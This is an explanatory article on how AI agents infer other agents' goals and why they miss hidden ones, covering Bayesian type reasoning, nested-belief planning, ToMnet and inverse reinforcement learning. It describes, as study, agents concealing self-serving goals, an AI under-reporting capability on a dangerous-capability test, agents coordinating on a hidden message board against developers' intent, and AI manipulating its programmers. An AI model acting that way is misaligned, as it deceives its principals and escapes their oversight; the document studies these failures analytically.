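# How AI agents model the motives of other AI agents, and why they miss hidden goals

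## What it means for one AI agent to model another's motives

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Most current agents combine a language model, a program that generates text, with tools for running code, sending messages or spending money. When such an agent works beside an agent that belongs to someone else, its success depends partly on whether it correctly identifies what the other agent is trying to achieve.

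Suppose two companies are building software together, and each sends an agent to manage the shared project budget. One agent asks for a larger allocation for testing, which its own company would carry out and bill for. The request may serve the project, since untested software tends to fail, or the agent may be quietly securing budget for its principal, the company it acts for. The other agent sees only the request and the reasons given for it, and must decide how far to trust them. The agent making this judgement is called the observer, and the agent that made the request is called the target.

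### Goals, beliefs and motives

A goal is an outcome that an agent acts to bring about. A belief is something the agent takes to be true about its situation. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. For example, part of a policy might be to ask for more testing money whenever a deadline slips.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes desires, beliefs and actions as a triad in which knowing any two often allows a reasonable guess at the third. In the budget case, the observer knows only the action. A target will ask for more testing if it wants the project to succeed and believes the code is fragile, but also if it wants revenue for its company and believes the code is fine. Smith and colleagues point out that biologists are better placed because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are good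 first guesses at what an animal wants, so its actions give a clue to what it believes. There is no comparably safe list of drives for a language model, so its goals and beliefs are often both uncertain.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use these to predict their actions. The term comes from psychology. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Premack and Woodruff (1978) for it and notes that children typically develop the ability between the ages of three and seven. In computer science, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) describes the same task more simply, defining a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the observed interaction history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, general type of behaviour or current goal. The function can be anything from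 a count of past actions to a set of probabilities over possible goals.

A motive here is the goal that best explains and predicts what an agent does. The word doesn't imply that the agent has experiences. This definition rests on the intentional stance, philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because doing so yields good predictions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this strategy makes no claim about what the system really is, and *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly defines agents as systems that adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a mouse and a piece of cheese. If the mouse goes left or right depending on where the cheese is, the hypothesis that it is seeking the cheese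 predicts its movements better than chance does, and to that extent the mouse is goal-directed. Some philosophers also require an internal structure that represents the belief or goal. The observer in the budget case doesn't have to settle that dispute, because it needs to know what the target will do with the money.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on the formal model the measurer chooses. Part of their case is that the same behaviour often fits both a general goal and a more specific one, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. An observer therefore can't expect to identify one true goal from behaviour, but it only needs to distinguish goals that call for different decisions. Whether to approve a testing budget, for example, depends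 on whether the target wants revenue or working software, but not on whether it wants the revenue this quarter or this year.

In their other example, two mice compete for cheese that each can smell, and one sees the other walk away from it. The other mouse may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Similarly, a target that asks for far too much testing money may have a hidden goal, or it may be bad at estimating costs. Inferring a motive from behaviour therefore also involves judging competence.

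### Undisclosed and concealed goals

A hidden goal is one that guides an agent's choices but that nobody has disclosed to the other agents, whether or not the agent tries to conceal it. Many hidden goals are ordinary. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), a technology vendor's account of its own demonstration, describes a traveller's agent that bargains with a hotel's agent. The traveller has a maximum price and the hotel a minimum, and neither side necessarily wants to reveal its limit. This need not involve deception. Each side can assume that the other has a limit and is missing only the figure, so a fixed program can determine whether a deal is possible, and neither agent has to guess at the other's motives. The observer in the budget case may be worse off, because it may not know that there is anything to ask about.

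Concealing a goal means trying to mislead others about it, as well as not disclosing it. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another entity in order to accomplish some outcome. For example, a target has an undisclosed goal if it never mentions that its own company bills for the testing, and it is concealing that goal if it also inflates the number of known bugs so that the observer will think the spending is necessary.

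In practice the line is difficult to draw, because an agent can mislead others without modelling what they believe. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as though it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that is some evidence of a learned habit. A similar test would work on the target. If it stops inflating bug counts once the observer starts checking them, and finds a different justification for the same sum, its behaviour depends on what the observer believes. If it keeps inflating the counts, habit is the more likely explanation.

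Both cases harm the budget, but the remedies differ. A direct question may be enough to reveal a goal the target simply hasn't mentioned, but a target that is concealing its goal has a reason to answer falsely.

### Four causes of failure

An observer can fail to anticipate a hidden goal for at least four reasons.

1. The observer has no model of the target's goals. It processes the request for testing money as it would a figure from a spreadsheet, and never asks what the target is after.
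2. The observer does not consider the true goal. It weighs whether the target cares more about quality or about speed, and the possibility that the target wants income for its own company never comes up.
3. The evidence does not distinguish the goals. A target devoted to the project and a target devoted to its company's revenue would both have sent the same request, with the same reasons.
4. The observer infers the goal but does not act on the inference. It writes in its notes that the target probably favours its own company, and then approves the full amount.

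All four cases look the same from the outside because the money goes through, but they need different fixes. More observation of the same kind doesn't help an observer that never considers goals, and it does little for one that has left the true goal off its list. If the evidence fits both goals, a more capable observer will do no better until it sees the target in a situation where the two goals lead to different choices, such as when an outside firm offers to do the testing for less. An observer that ignores its own conclusions needs a different way of making decisions, and more information about the target won't provide one.

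AI agents often seem to have trouble using theory of mind, not just to lack it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a research post from the developer of the Claude models, describes agents that cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but stumble when they must treat one another as peers with their own goals. Every model in its experiments understood in the abstract that sources of information have incentives, but was not disposed to act on that knowledge unless prompted. Shapira, Sap and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, similarly interpret earlier tests as showing that agents often fail to determine whether and how to use theory of mind without added structure for reasoning about others. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in the Gradient Institute report *Risk Analysis Techniques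 for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list "deficient theory of mind" as one of six failure modes, but their report is a risk analysis of agents under a single organisation's control and includes no experiment on the point.

### Missing a goal and imagining one

An observer can miss a hidden goal or suspect one that does not exist. In the budget case, the project pays for unnecessary testing if the observer trusts a self-serving target. Distrusting an honest target leaves the project without testing it needs and may also harm relations between the two companies.

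How suspicious the observer must be before it refuses a request depends on the loss from each kind of mistake. Suppose it can only approve or refuse, and a correct decision causes no loss. Let $p$ be the probability that the request is self-serving, $M$ the loss from approving a self-serving request and $F$ the loss from refusing an honest one. Refusal has the lower expected loss when $pM > (1-p)F$, or $p > F/(F+M)$. If approving a self-serving request would waste 90,000 dollars and refusing an honest one would cause 10,000 dollars of damage, the observer should refuse when $p$ exceeds 0.1. If the two amounts are swapped, it should refuse only when $p$ exceeds 0.9. An observer that puts $p$ at 0.5 should therefore refuse in the first case and approve in the second, even though its opinion of the target is the same in both.

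Real observers have more options. They can release the money in stages, ask for invoices or refer the matter to a person, all of which reduce the harm from both mistakes. General advice to be more suspicious does not do this. Anthropic points out that a listener that relies on an unreliable source needs more scepticism, while a group that ignores the one member with the decisive fact needs more openness, so changing how much agents trust each other overall helps in one case and hurts in the other. The observer needs to be able to tell the cases apart.

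### Where agents now meet

Much of the early work on modelling other agents concerned competitive games such as chess, in which the opponent's goal, to win, is known from the start. But Albrecht and Stone recount that by 1978 researchers were also working on ways to recognise an agent's unknown goals and plans, and that in the 1980s they applied such methods to dialogue systems that had to work out what a user intended. Agents built on language models now face the same problem with one another. Anthropic, which sells agents, points to shared codebases and markets, and thinks it plausible that exchanges between agents will outnumber those that involve people before anyone understands what makes them go well. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that already deploy their own agents to deal with customers and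 to transact, so that a retailer or a bank increasingly faces a system that represents a customer.

Agents also meet through message channels. Shapira and colleagues gave agents email accounts and access to Discord, a group messaging service, and had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reviews security incidents in which agents coordinated through a hidden message board and public code repositories, though their developers had meant them to work independently.

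In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads an industry standards body, proposes better identification as an answer to the problem of trust. He asks who or what is on the other end when an agent starts a transaction, and calls for verifiable proof that a human authorised it. Such proof would stop impostors, but it would not tell the observer in the budget case what the target is trying to achieve with its request. That observer already knows which company the target represents and may even know that the company authorised the request.

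### What theory, experiments and case reports can contribute

A mathematical proof can show that two goals produce exactly the same behaviour in a given set of situations, so no observer, however capable, could tell them apart by watching the target in those situations. No number of experiments could establish this. The conclusion holds only under the proof's assumptions, such as that the target chooses its actions rationally, and whether agents built on language models meet those assumptions has to be tested empirically.

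In an experiment, researchers can give the target a hidden goal through its instructions or training, then count how often the observer finds it. They can also change one thing at a time, which helps separate the causes of failure. For example, if they tell the observer the target's goal and it still approves the inflated budget, the fault lies in how it acts on that information. These experiments are weaker evidence about ordinary use. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model instructed to play a deceiver intends to deceive, since it may only be following a script. Reid and colleagues warn that behaviour in game-like scenarios may not carry over to deployment, and that small changes in prompt wording can alter how a group of agents behaves.

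Case reports describe what agents did in unscripted situations, and can reveal failures that no experimenter thought to test for. But nobody assigned the hidden goal, so investigators have to reconstruct the motive from logs and messages, usually with several competing explanations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) calls the current evidence of deliberate scheming by AI systems limited and often anecdotal. It also cautions against inferring good aims from good conduct, because a system with other aims may find it useful to be helpful. Anderson labels some of his claims about the recent incidents speculative because many details, including how much safety training the models had received, were still unclear when he wrote. A case report may therefore clearly show that one agent misjudged another without showing which of the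 four causes was responsible.

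## How artificial agents represent the goals of others

An observer's likely mistakes depend partly on what it tracks. An observer with no record of the target's goals can't foresee what those goals will lead to, while one that keeps a list of possible goals can miss a goal that isn't on the list. Designers have tried both approaches, as well as richer models, which generally require more computation and stronger assumptions about how the target thinks.

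### Other agents as part of the environment

An agent can plan without any model of the agents around it. It only needs to know how likely each outcome is after each of its own actions, and those probabilities already include any influence from other agents. In the budget case, the observer might learn from experience that approving a testing request leads to fewer bugs seven times out of ten. The target's honesty or greed affects that figure, but the observer can't separate its effect from that of the code's difficulty.

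The standard mathematical model of such a planner is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent can't see the full state of the world, so it assigns each possible state a probability, updates these probabilities with each observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over time. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) points out that a POMDP can represent other agents only as noise in the environment.

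They use a game to show what a player loses by not modeling the other player. A player faces two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger that takes 100 from the player's score. Listening for a growl takes 1 from the score, and the growl comes from the correct side 85% of the time. A second player faces the same doors, and whenever either player opens one, the tiger moves to a door chosen at random, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. A player with no model of the other assumes that on each turn each door opens by itself with probability 0.1 and that nothing happens with probability 0.8. Two growls from the same side count for less than they would if the player were alone, because the tiger may have moved between them. The assumed probabilities also stay the same however long the two play together, because the player's model contains nothing about the other player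 that could be revised.

An observer could keep re-estimating its environment from experience instead of modelling the other agent's goals, but if that agent, the target, is learning too, the rules will seem to change. Suppose the observer approves any request that comes with a list of known bugs, because such requests have turned out well. The target notices and starts attaching a list to every request. Bug lists then stop predicting good results, and the observer can't see why. It can relearn the probabilities, but by then the target may have found something else that works. An observer that modelled the target as wanting money could have predicted that it would start attaching lists to everything.

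### An AI kept from modelling minds

Most designers who build agents without models of other minds do so for simplicity, but *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, considers limiting such models for safety. In philosopher Nick Bostrom's terminology, a genie is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. The designers of a behaviorist genie prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows.

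The case for preventing an AI from modeling minds in detail is that many of the dangers of advanced AI seem to require such modeling. An AI that can't predict its programmers' reactions will find it hard to manipulate them. It also won't simulate people in so much detail that the simulated people might be sapient and come to harm, a possibility that Arbital calls "mindcrime". The restriction would also keep the AI from reasoning about distant superintelligences and make it somewhat harder for the AI to improve itself. The AI could still be extremely good with material objects and technology, and so do very valuable work.

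Arbital also calls the restriction very severe. It would block several obvious ways of teaching an AI what people value, and most of the other problems of building a safe genie would remain. It is also hard to implement, because the AI or its overseers would need a reliable way to tell when it was modelling a person, or even something people have partly shaped, such as a market price or a bug report. Human monitors could instead approve each new subject before the AI models it, but they couldn't keep up if the AI proposed one every second. A commenter on the entry doubts that anyone would accept such a large loss of usefulness. The commenter adds that if an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it that will probably cause trouble anyway.

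The entry is mainly about what an AI might do with a model of minds, but the proposal also affects what the AI would miss. In the budget case, a behaviorist observer could learn how many bugs each round of testing finds and what it costs. If the approved models included simple habits, it could predict that the target will ask for more money after the next missed deadline. It could not work out that a company paid by the hour has a reason to exaggerate, or that the target will change its story once someone starts checking. The designers would have deliberately built in the first of the four causes of failure, having no model of the target's goals. Among agents with their own interests, such an AI would need a person or a separate system to watch for hidden goals.

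### Predicting actions without goals

An observer can also model the target's behaviour without inferring its purpose. Albrecht and Stone call this policy reconstruction, because the observer tries to recover the rule the target follows. The oldest example is fictitious play, which dates from 1951. The observer counts how often the target has taken each action and uses those frequencies as probabilities. If the target has asked for more money in eight of the past ten weeks, the observer gives a request next week a probability of 0.8.

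A better predictor keeps separate counts for different circumstances, such as weeks with and without a missed deadline. It is hard to know which circumstances matter. An observer that distinguishes too few makes unreliable predictions, but one that distinguishes too many rarely sees the same circumstances twice. If it distinguishes every sequence of ten past observations, each with four possible values, it needs more than a million ($4^{10}$) separate sets of counts. Albrecht and Stone describe several methods for dealing with this problem. One discards the combinations of circumstances that give the least certain predictions. Another finds the most similar past cases and predicts that the target will do what it did then. A third fits the smallest simple machine that reproduces everything the target has done so far. Some methods also give recent actions more weight, in case the target is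 changing.

One advantage of working from actions alone is that the observer doesn't have to assume that the target is rational or even has a goal, so a wrong guess about the goal can't mislead it. Albrecht and Stone note that many of these methods work the same way whether the agents' goals agree or conflict.

Predicting from past actions works poorly in new situations. When an outside firm first offers to do the testing for less, a record of past requests doesn't help the observer predict whether the target will welcome the offer or resist it, because the choice has never come up. Searching for similar cases may even mislead the observer if both goals led to the same action in the most similar ones. The survey makes the general point that it can be hard to generalise from observed actions to unseen situations without knowing the other agent's preferences. This is a serious limitation for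 detecting hidden goals, because the situations that matter most may be ones in which the goal affects behaviour for the first time.

Some observers predict a label instead of an action. Researchers have trained programs on recordings of experts playing the strategy game *StarCraft*, each labelled with one of six strategies, and the programs learned to identify a player's strategy. A label such as "aggressive" is closer to a motive than a count of past moves. But people have to choose the labels and collect examples of each before training starts, and they are unlikely to have labelled examples of a goal that has stayed hidden.

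### Inferring a goal from a list of candidates

If the observer can list the goals the target might have, it can use probability theory to decide among them. Albrecht and Stone call this type-based reasoning. A type is a complete description of how an agent would behave, and here each type describes an agent with a particular goal. The idea that players hold beliefs about one another's types goes back to the game theorist John Harsanyi's 1967 work.

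The observer begins with a prior, the probability it gives to each goal before it sees the target do anything. It also needs to know how likely each action would be under each goal. When the target acts, the observer multiplies the prior for each goal by the probability of the action under that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new probability is the posterior. For a goal $g$ and an action $a$, Bayes' rule gives

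$$P(g \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid g')\,P(g')}.$$

A common way to get from a goal to the probability of an action is to assume that the target usually, but not always, does what serves the goal best:

$$P(a \mid g) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, U_g(a)\big).$$

$U_g(a)$ is the utility of action $a$, or how much it is worth to an agent with goal $g$. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent chooses the better option. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it makes fewer mistakes.

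Suppose the target is either cooperative and wants the project to succeed, or covert and wants money for its own company. The observer gives the covert goal a prior of 0.10 and sets $\beta$ to 2. On each occasion the target can either grab extra budget or show restraint. A covert agent values a grab at 1 and restraint at 0, while a cooperative agent values a grab at 0 and restraint at 1. A covert agent therefore grabs with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.881, and a cooperative agent with probability $1/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.119. The likelihood ratio is $e^2$, so a grab is about 7.4 times as probable from a covert agent as from a cooperative one.

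After one grab, the probability that the target is covert is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.881}{0.10 \times 0.881 + 0.90 \times 0.119} \approx 0.45.$$

If the target makes each choice independently, the observer can use this posterior as its new prior and repeat the calculation. A second grab then raises the probability to about 0.86. The same grabs have very different effects on observers with different priors.

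| Prior for the covert goal | After one grab | After two grabs | After three grabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether 0.45 is high enough to refuse a request depends on the threshold set by the losses. If any request from a covert agent counts as self-serving, an observer with a threshold of 0.1 should refuse after one grab, while an observer with a threshold of 0.9 should refuse only after the third.

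The inference also depends on $\beta$, the observer's assumption about how competent the target is. At $\beta = 5$, a single grab raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.94, because a cooperative agent would almost never make that mistake. At $\beta = 0.5$, it rises only to 0.15. Two observers with the same prior can therefore infer different motives from the same action if they disagree about how often cooperative agents make mistakes.

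The method cannot detect a covert goal whose prior is 0. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the goal's probability stays at 0 even after the observer sees a thousand grabs. Leaving the goal off the list has the same effect. This is the second cause of failure, in which the observer does not consider the true goal.

The third cause is evidence that does not distinguish the goals. A covert agent might show restraint because it is waiting for a larger budget or knows that someone is watching. If restraint is equally probable under both goals, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior stays at 0.10, however often the observer sees restraint. The observer is then right to stay uncertain. It does worse if it does not realise that a covert agent would hold back and keeps using the original probabilities. One act of restraint then lowers its suspicion from 0.10 to about 0.015,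 and a second lowers it to 0.002.

#### When the list is wrong

An observer may not notice that the true goal is missing from its list. Albrecht and Stone warn that beliefs over a list of types can't express the possibility that the whole list is wrong, because Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another. Suppose an observer that has never thought of a covert goal gives a probability of 0.9 to a cooperative target and 0.1 to a careless one that grabs half the time by accident. A covert target then grabs five times in a row. A careless agent would do this about 3% of the time and a cooperative one almost never, so the observer ends up more than 99% sure that the target is careless. It might offer help with cost estimates. To catch the mistake, the observer also has to check how well its best explanation fits, and an explanation that gives the observed behavior only a 3% chance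 fits poorly.

A list of possible agent types can be useful even if it is imperfect. Albrecht and Stone cite experiments in which several agents had to coordinate on a grid to catch a moving prey. A program that reasoned about its partners' types did well even when none of the listed types was exactly right, as long as some were similar. To help detect a hidden goal, however, a listed type must resemble the target in the behavior that would reveal that goal. For example, a careless agent may send the same requests as one with a covert goal, but only the latter will resist an independent audit.

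The method also has theoretical support. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who learn in this way come to predict future play with arbitrary accuracy, provided that they don't assign a prior of 0 to anything that can actually happen. The theorem is only about predicting play, so an observer can predict accurately and still not know the target's goal if two goals produce the same play.

An observer can sometimes get better evidence by acting. In the budget case, it could ask an outside firm for a quote and see how the target responds. Some type-based methods calculate how much an action is likely to reveal about the other agent and weigh that against the action's downsides. They can also account for the risk that a test will change the behaviour it was meant to measure, for example by warning a covert target that the observer is suspicious.

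#### Working backwards from plans

Real behaviour is usually a sequence of actions rather than a single choice. A target might spend a week gathering bug reports, then a day talking to the project manager, and only then ask for money. To estimate how probable such a sequence is under a given goal, the observer can plan what it would do with that goal in the target's position. It repeats this for each goal and compares the resulting plans with what the target did. This method is called inverse planning because it uses a planner to infer goals from actions. Inverse reinforcement learning is a closely related method that infers the rewards an agent is pursuing from its actions.

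*Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (Milch and Koller, 2013) describes a system of this kind. The system assumes that an agent acts rationally and uses the agent's preferences and observations to calculate how likely it is to take each action in each circumstance, so an expert doesn't have to specify these probabilities. It can then infer the agent's preferences, or facts that only the agent knows, from the agent's actions. In the paper's example, one state may have secretly tested whether another's defence against a weapon works, so its decision to buy the weapon is evidence about the defence. In the budget case, the requests of a target that has already seen the test results might reveal something about the code, but only to an observer that has some idea of what the target wants.

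Negotiation programs use the same approach on a smaller scale. Albrecht and Stone describe one that lists a limited number of weightings the other side might give to the issues, then updates the probability of each weighting after every bid. This works well when the only unknown is how much an agent cares about the issues already under negotiation. Other programs compare an agent's actions with a library of known plans. These libraries are tedious to write and may be incomplete, and most of these programs assume the agent doesn't know it is being watched.

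### What A believes B believes

A target's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its goals, and some of those beliefs are about the observer. If a target, B, pads its invoices, it may do so partly because it believes the observer, A, can't check them. To predict whether B will keep padding them, A needs to model what B believes A knows.

Milch and Koller's system answers precisely stated questions about what agents believe about each other's beliefs. A user can ask, for instance, whether A believes with probability at least 0.3 that, if A orders an audit, B will believe with probability at least 0.9 that A is suspicious. The system computes what each agent has observed, what it should conclude from that, and what the other agent should conclude about its conclusion. It assumes a common prior, meaning that all the agents began with the same probabilities and differ only in what they have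 observed since. The version that handles decisions also allows only one agent to act.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, who first published their framework in 2005, let both agents act repeatedly. Their interactive POMDP extends an ordinary POMDP by adding models of the other agent to the things A is uncertain about. These models are nested in levels. At level 0, an agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents' actions as noise. At level 1, A has beliefs about the world and about a level-0 B. At level 2, A also has beliefs about what B believes about A, and so on.

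Suppose that in the tiger game, A doesn't know where the tiger is and knows that B doesn't either. Both listen. A hears a growl on the left and no creak that would suggest B has opened a door, so it gives a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being on the left. It also reasons that if the tiger is on the left, B most likely heard the same growl and drew the same conclusion. A can use this to predict what B will do next. In a three-turn version in which A starts with no idea what B believes, A hears the same things and gives a probability of 0.97 to B listening on the next turn, while the player that treated B as noise stayed at 0.8. Since B is unlikely to open a door and move the tiger, A can rely more on what it has heard. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi found that modelling B in this way raised A's expected payoff in games of two and three turns and made no difference in a one-turn game.

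In the example, A knows B's payoffs from the start and is uncertain only about B's beliefs, so the example doesn't test whether A can find a hidden goal. The framework also allows A to be uncertain about payoffs, but then every possible goal has to be combined with every possible set of beliefs, and the amount of computation grows quickly. If A considers $M$ models at each of $l$ levels, it has to solve on the order of $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models and three levels, that is about a thousand POMDPs, each of which is already hard to solve. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the computation by tracking a random sample of the possible nested beliefs. Sampling addresses the large number of beliefs but not the large number of possible plans.

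Adding levels of reasoning never fully removes the difficulty. An agent that reasons to a fixed depth may fail to predict an opponent that reasons more deeply, and an agent with no limit would have to model the other agent modelling it in return, without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this impossibility to that of writing a program that can decide whether any given program will ever stop, known as the halting problem.

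#### Being wrong about the game

An agent can also be mistaken about what kind of situation it is in. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) models this with influence diagrams, which are graphs of uncertain facts, decisions and payoffs. Arrows show how these affect one another and what each agent can see. The paper extends this approach so that each agent can have its own diagram of the situation and its own view of which diagram the others have in mind.

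In their example, a person is deciding whether to deploy an AI system and wants to know whether it reports its capabilities honestly. The person can already see how capable the system is. The AI wrongly believes that it is taking a test for dangerous capabilities, that the person can see only its report, and that the person wants to deploy a weak system but not a strong one. The AI gains 1 if the person deploys it and loses 1 otherwise. The person gains 1 from deploying an honest system, loses 5 from deploying a dishonest one, and gets 0 from not deploying.

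Foxabbott and colleagues work out what happens by starting from the innermost belief. The AI believes that the person expects an honest report. In the test the AI has in mind, such a person would deploy a system that reports low capability and reject one that reports high capability, so the AI always reports low capability and expects to be deployed. The person knows about the AI's mistake and predicts this report. They compare it with the capability they can see and deploy the system only if the two match. A highly capable AI is therefore rejected for hiding its ability, when an honest report would have led to deployment.

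The AI attributes a goal, a belief and a rational choice to the person, but it fails because the goal is wrong. It also gives the true situation a probability of 0, as in the Bayesian example. The chance of high capability in the example is only 0.1, so in nine cases out of ten the low report is true, the person deploys the system, and the AI predicts correctly. An agent can therefore misunderstand another's goal completely and still predict its actions most of the time.

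A common prior would rule this example out, since the AI assigns zero probability to the situation that the person is certain of. Foxabbott and colleagues drop the assumption, so their diagrams can describe agents that start with incompatible beliefs about the world. Someone must still specify those beliefs, because the method works out how agents with given beliefs would act but does not show how an observer would discover them. In the finite version, the innermost agent has a fixed policy and no beliefs, which makes it part of the environment again.

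### Learning to model other agents

In all of these methods that infer goals or beliefs, a designer decides in advance what a goal is and how it leads to action. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a neural network could learn this by observing agents. The network, ToMnet, has three parts. The first summarises an agent's character as a short list of numbers, based on its behaviour in past episodes. The second summarises the agent's present state of mind, based on its actions so far in the current episode. The third combines both summaries with the current situation to predict the agent's next action.

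The agents moved through gridworlds, simple mazes of 11 by 11 squares with walls and four coloured objects. Each agent had its own rewards for reaching the objects, usually with a strong preference for one of them, and received a small penalty for every step. ToMnet's input included the whole maze and every move, but not the rewards. From an agent's behaviour in one maze, it predicted which object the agent would go for in another, and its predictions improved with more examples of the agent's past behaviour. Stating the agent's goal was not part of its task, but in the simplest version its numerical summaries grouped the agents by their favourite object.

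In another test, the researchers gave a fifth of the agents a large penalty for moving, so these agents generally took whatever was nearest. If ToMnet had observed an agent travel a long way to an object, it predicted that the agent would seek out the same object again from any position. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet's prediction was less confident, because either preference or convenience could explain the choice. An observer needs to make the same kind of judgement when a target asks for the easiest and most obvious thing.

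The best-known experiment in the paper adapts the Sally-Anne test from child psychology. In the original test, a child watches someone put an object in one place and leave, after which someone else moves it. The experimenter then asks where the first person will look for the object, and a child who understands false beliefs names the original place. In the gridworld version, agents could see only a 5-by-5 area around themselves and had to visit a marked square before going to their favourite object. When an agent reached the marked square, the objects sometimes swapped places. An agent that could see the swap became much less likely to turn back to where its favourite object had been, while a swap out of view did not affect the agent's next move.

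ToMnet's input included every swap, so it had to separate that information from what the agent could see. It correctly predicted that agents would be more likely to return to the old location after a swap they couldn't see. However, it did not learn a sharp boundary between swaps the agents could and couldn't see, and it somewhat overestimated how much distant swaps would affect them. The pattern appeared even when the training data contained no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning can arise from observing competent agents with limited vision, and they don't attribute it to any special feature of their network.

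A learned model can also find patterns that its designers missed. Among agents with sight but no memory, ToMnet separated those that followed walls on the left from those that followed them on the right, a difference the researchers hadn't known about. An observer with a fixed list could not have done this. But in an early experiment with agents that moved at random according to fixed individual habits, ToMnet predicted new agents better when they came from the population it had trained on. If no agent in the training population has a covert goal, a learned observer may be about as poorly prepared for one as a Bayesian observer that gives such goals a very low prior.

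ToMnet also can't find goals that don't affect behaviour. Some agents were blind, so they couldn't move towards the object they preferred. ToMnet's estimate of their preference stayed at its starting point, just as the Bayesian posterior stayed at 0.10 when both types showed restraint.

The experiments were deliberately simple. ToMnet had a complete view of the maze, which real observers lack, and it only made predictions, so the experiments did not test whether an agent could use such a model to make better decisions. Rabinowitz and colleagues list telling friendly agents from adversarial ones as future work. They also trained a version to predict agents' beliefs explicitly, but this required the agents to report their beliefs during training, and an agent with something to hide would have reason to report falsely. They also doubted that the method would scale.

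### Language models

A language model learns to predict text, and much of that text is about people who want things and what they do to get them. An agent built on one can therefore infer a goal from an email or a log without a list of candidate goals or a rule for updating them. If it sees the testing request and the billing terms, it may write that the target's company stands to profit. It can consider any goal the model can describe, including ones that no designer thought of. But it may not come up with the right one, and whether it does may depend on the wording of the instructions.

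A language model also has no separate variable for the target's goal. Whatever corresponds to that goal is mixed in with everything else in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In the Bayesian observer, by contrast, a designer can look up the figure of 0.45, check the calculation, change the prior, and make the decision depend on the result. *Machine Theory of Mind* describes a milder version of this problem. In its more complex mazes, ToMnet's summaries were hard to interpret until the researchers added a penalty that forced the network to compress them. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) argues that language models do represent what other agents believe. But finding such a representation wouldn't show that the model relies on it when deciding what to do. Tests of the models' outputs don't settle this either, and the same paper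 notes that prompts based on false-belief tests have given mixed results.

The lack of a goal variable helps explain the fourth cause of failure, in which the observer makes an inference but does not act on it. A program that decides by comparing a posterior with a threshold has to use the posterior. When a language model writes "the target may be favouring its own company", that sentence becomes part of the model's context but may not affect whether it approves the request.

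A designer could add the missing variable. Albrecht and Stone note that a type can be a black box as long as it assigns probabilities to actions, so a language model could estimate how likely each action would be under each goal on a list. An ordinary program could then apply Bayes' rule to those estimates and make the decision, and the designer could check the probability of a covert goal at any time. But the observer would again depend on someone having listed the right goal, and on the language model's estimates of how an agent with that goal would behave.

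## Theory: what behaviour can reveal about a goal

An observer may be unable to work out what the target wants, even if the target acts as it would with nobody watching and the observer can watch for as long as it likes. Several mathematical results show why.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Reinforcement learning looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible, given a reward function that assigns a number to each state. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studies this problem for a target that always acts optimally. The target can see which state it is in, and each of its actions leads to other states with known probabilities. A reward $n$ steps in the future counts for $\gamma^n$ of its full value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

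Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. A reward function $R$ does so exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

$R$ lists the reward for each state. $P_\pi$ is a table of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, $P_a$ is the same table for action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the total discounted reward that the target can expect from each state onwards. The condition requires that, in every state, following the policy is worth at least as much as taking action $a$ once and then returning to the policy.

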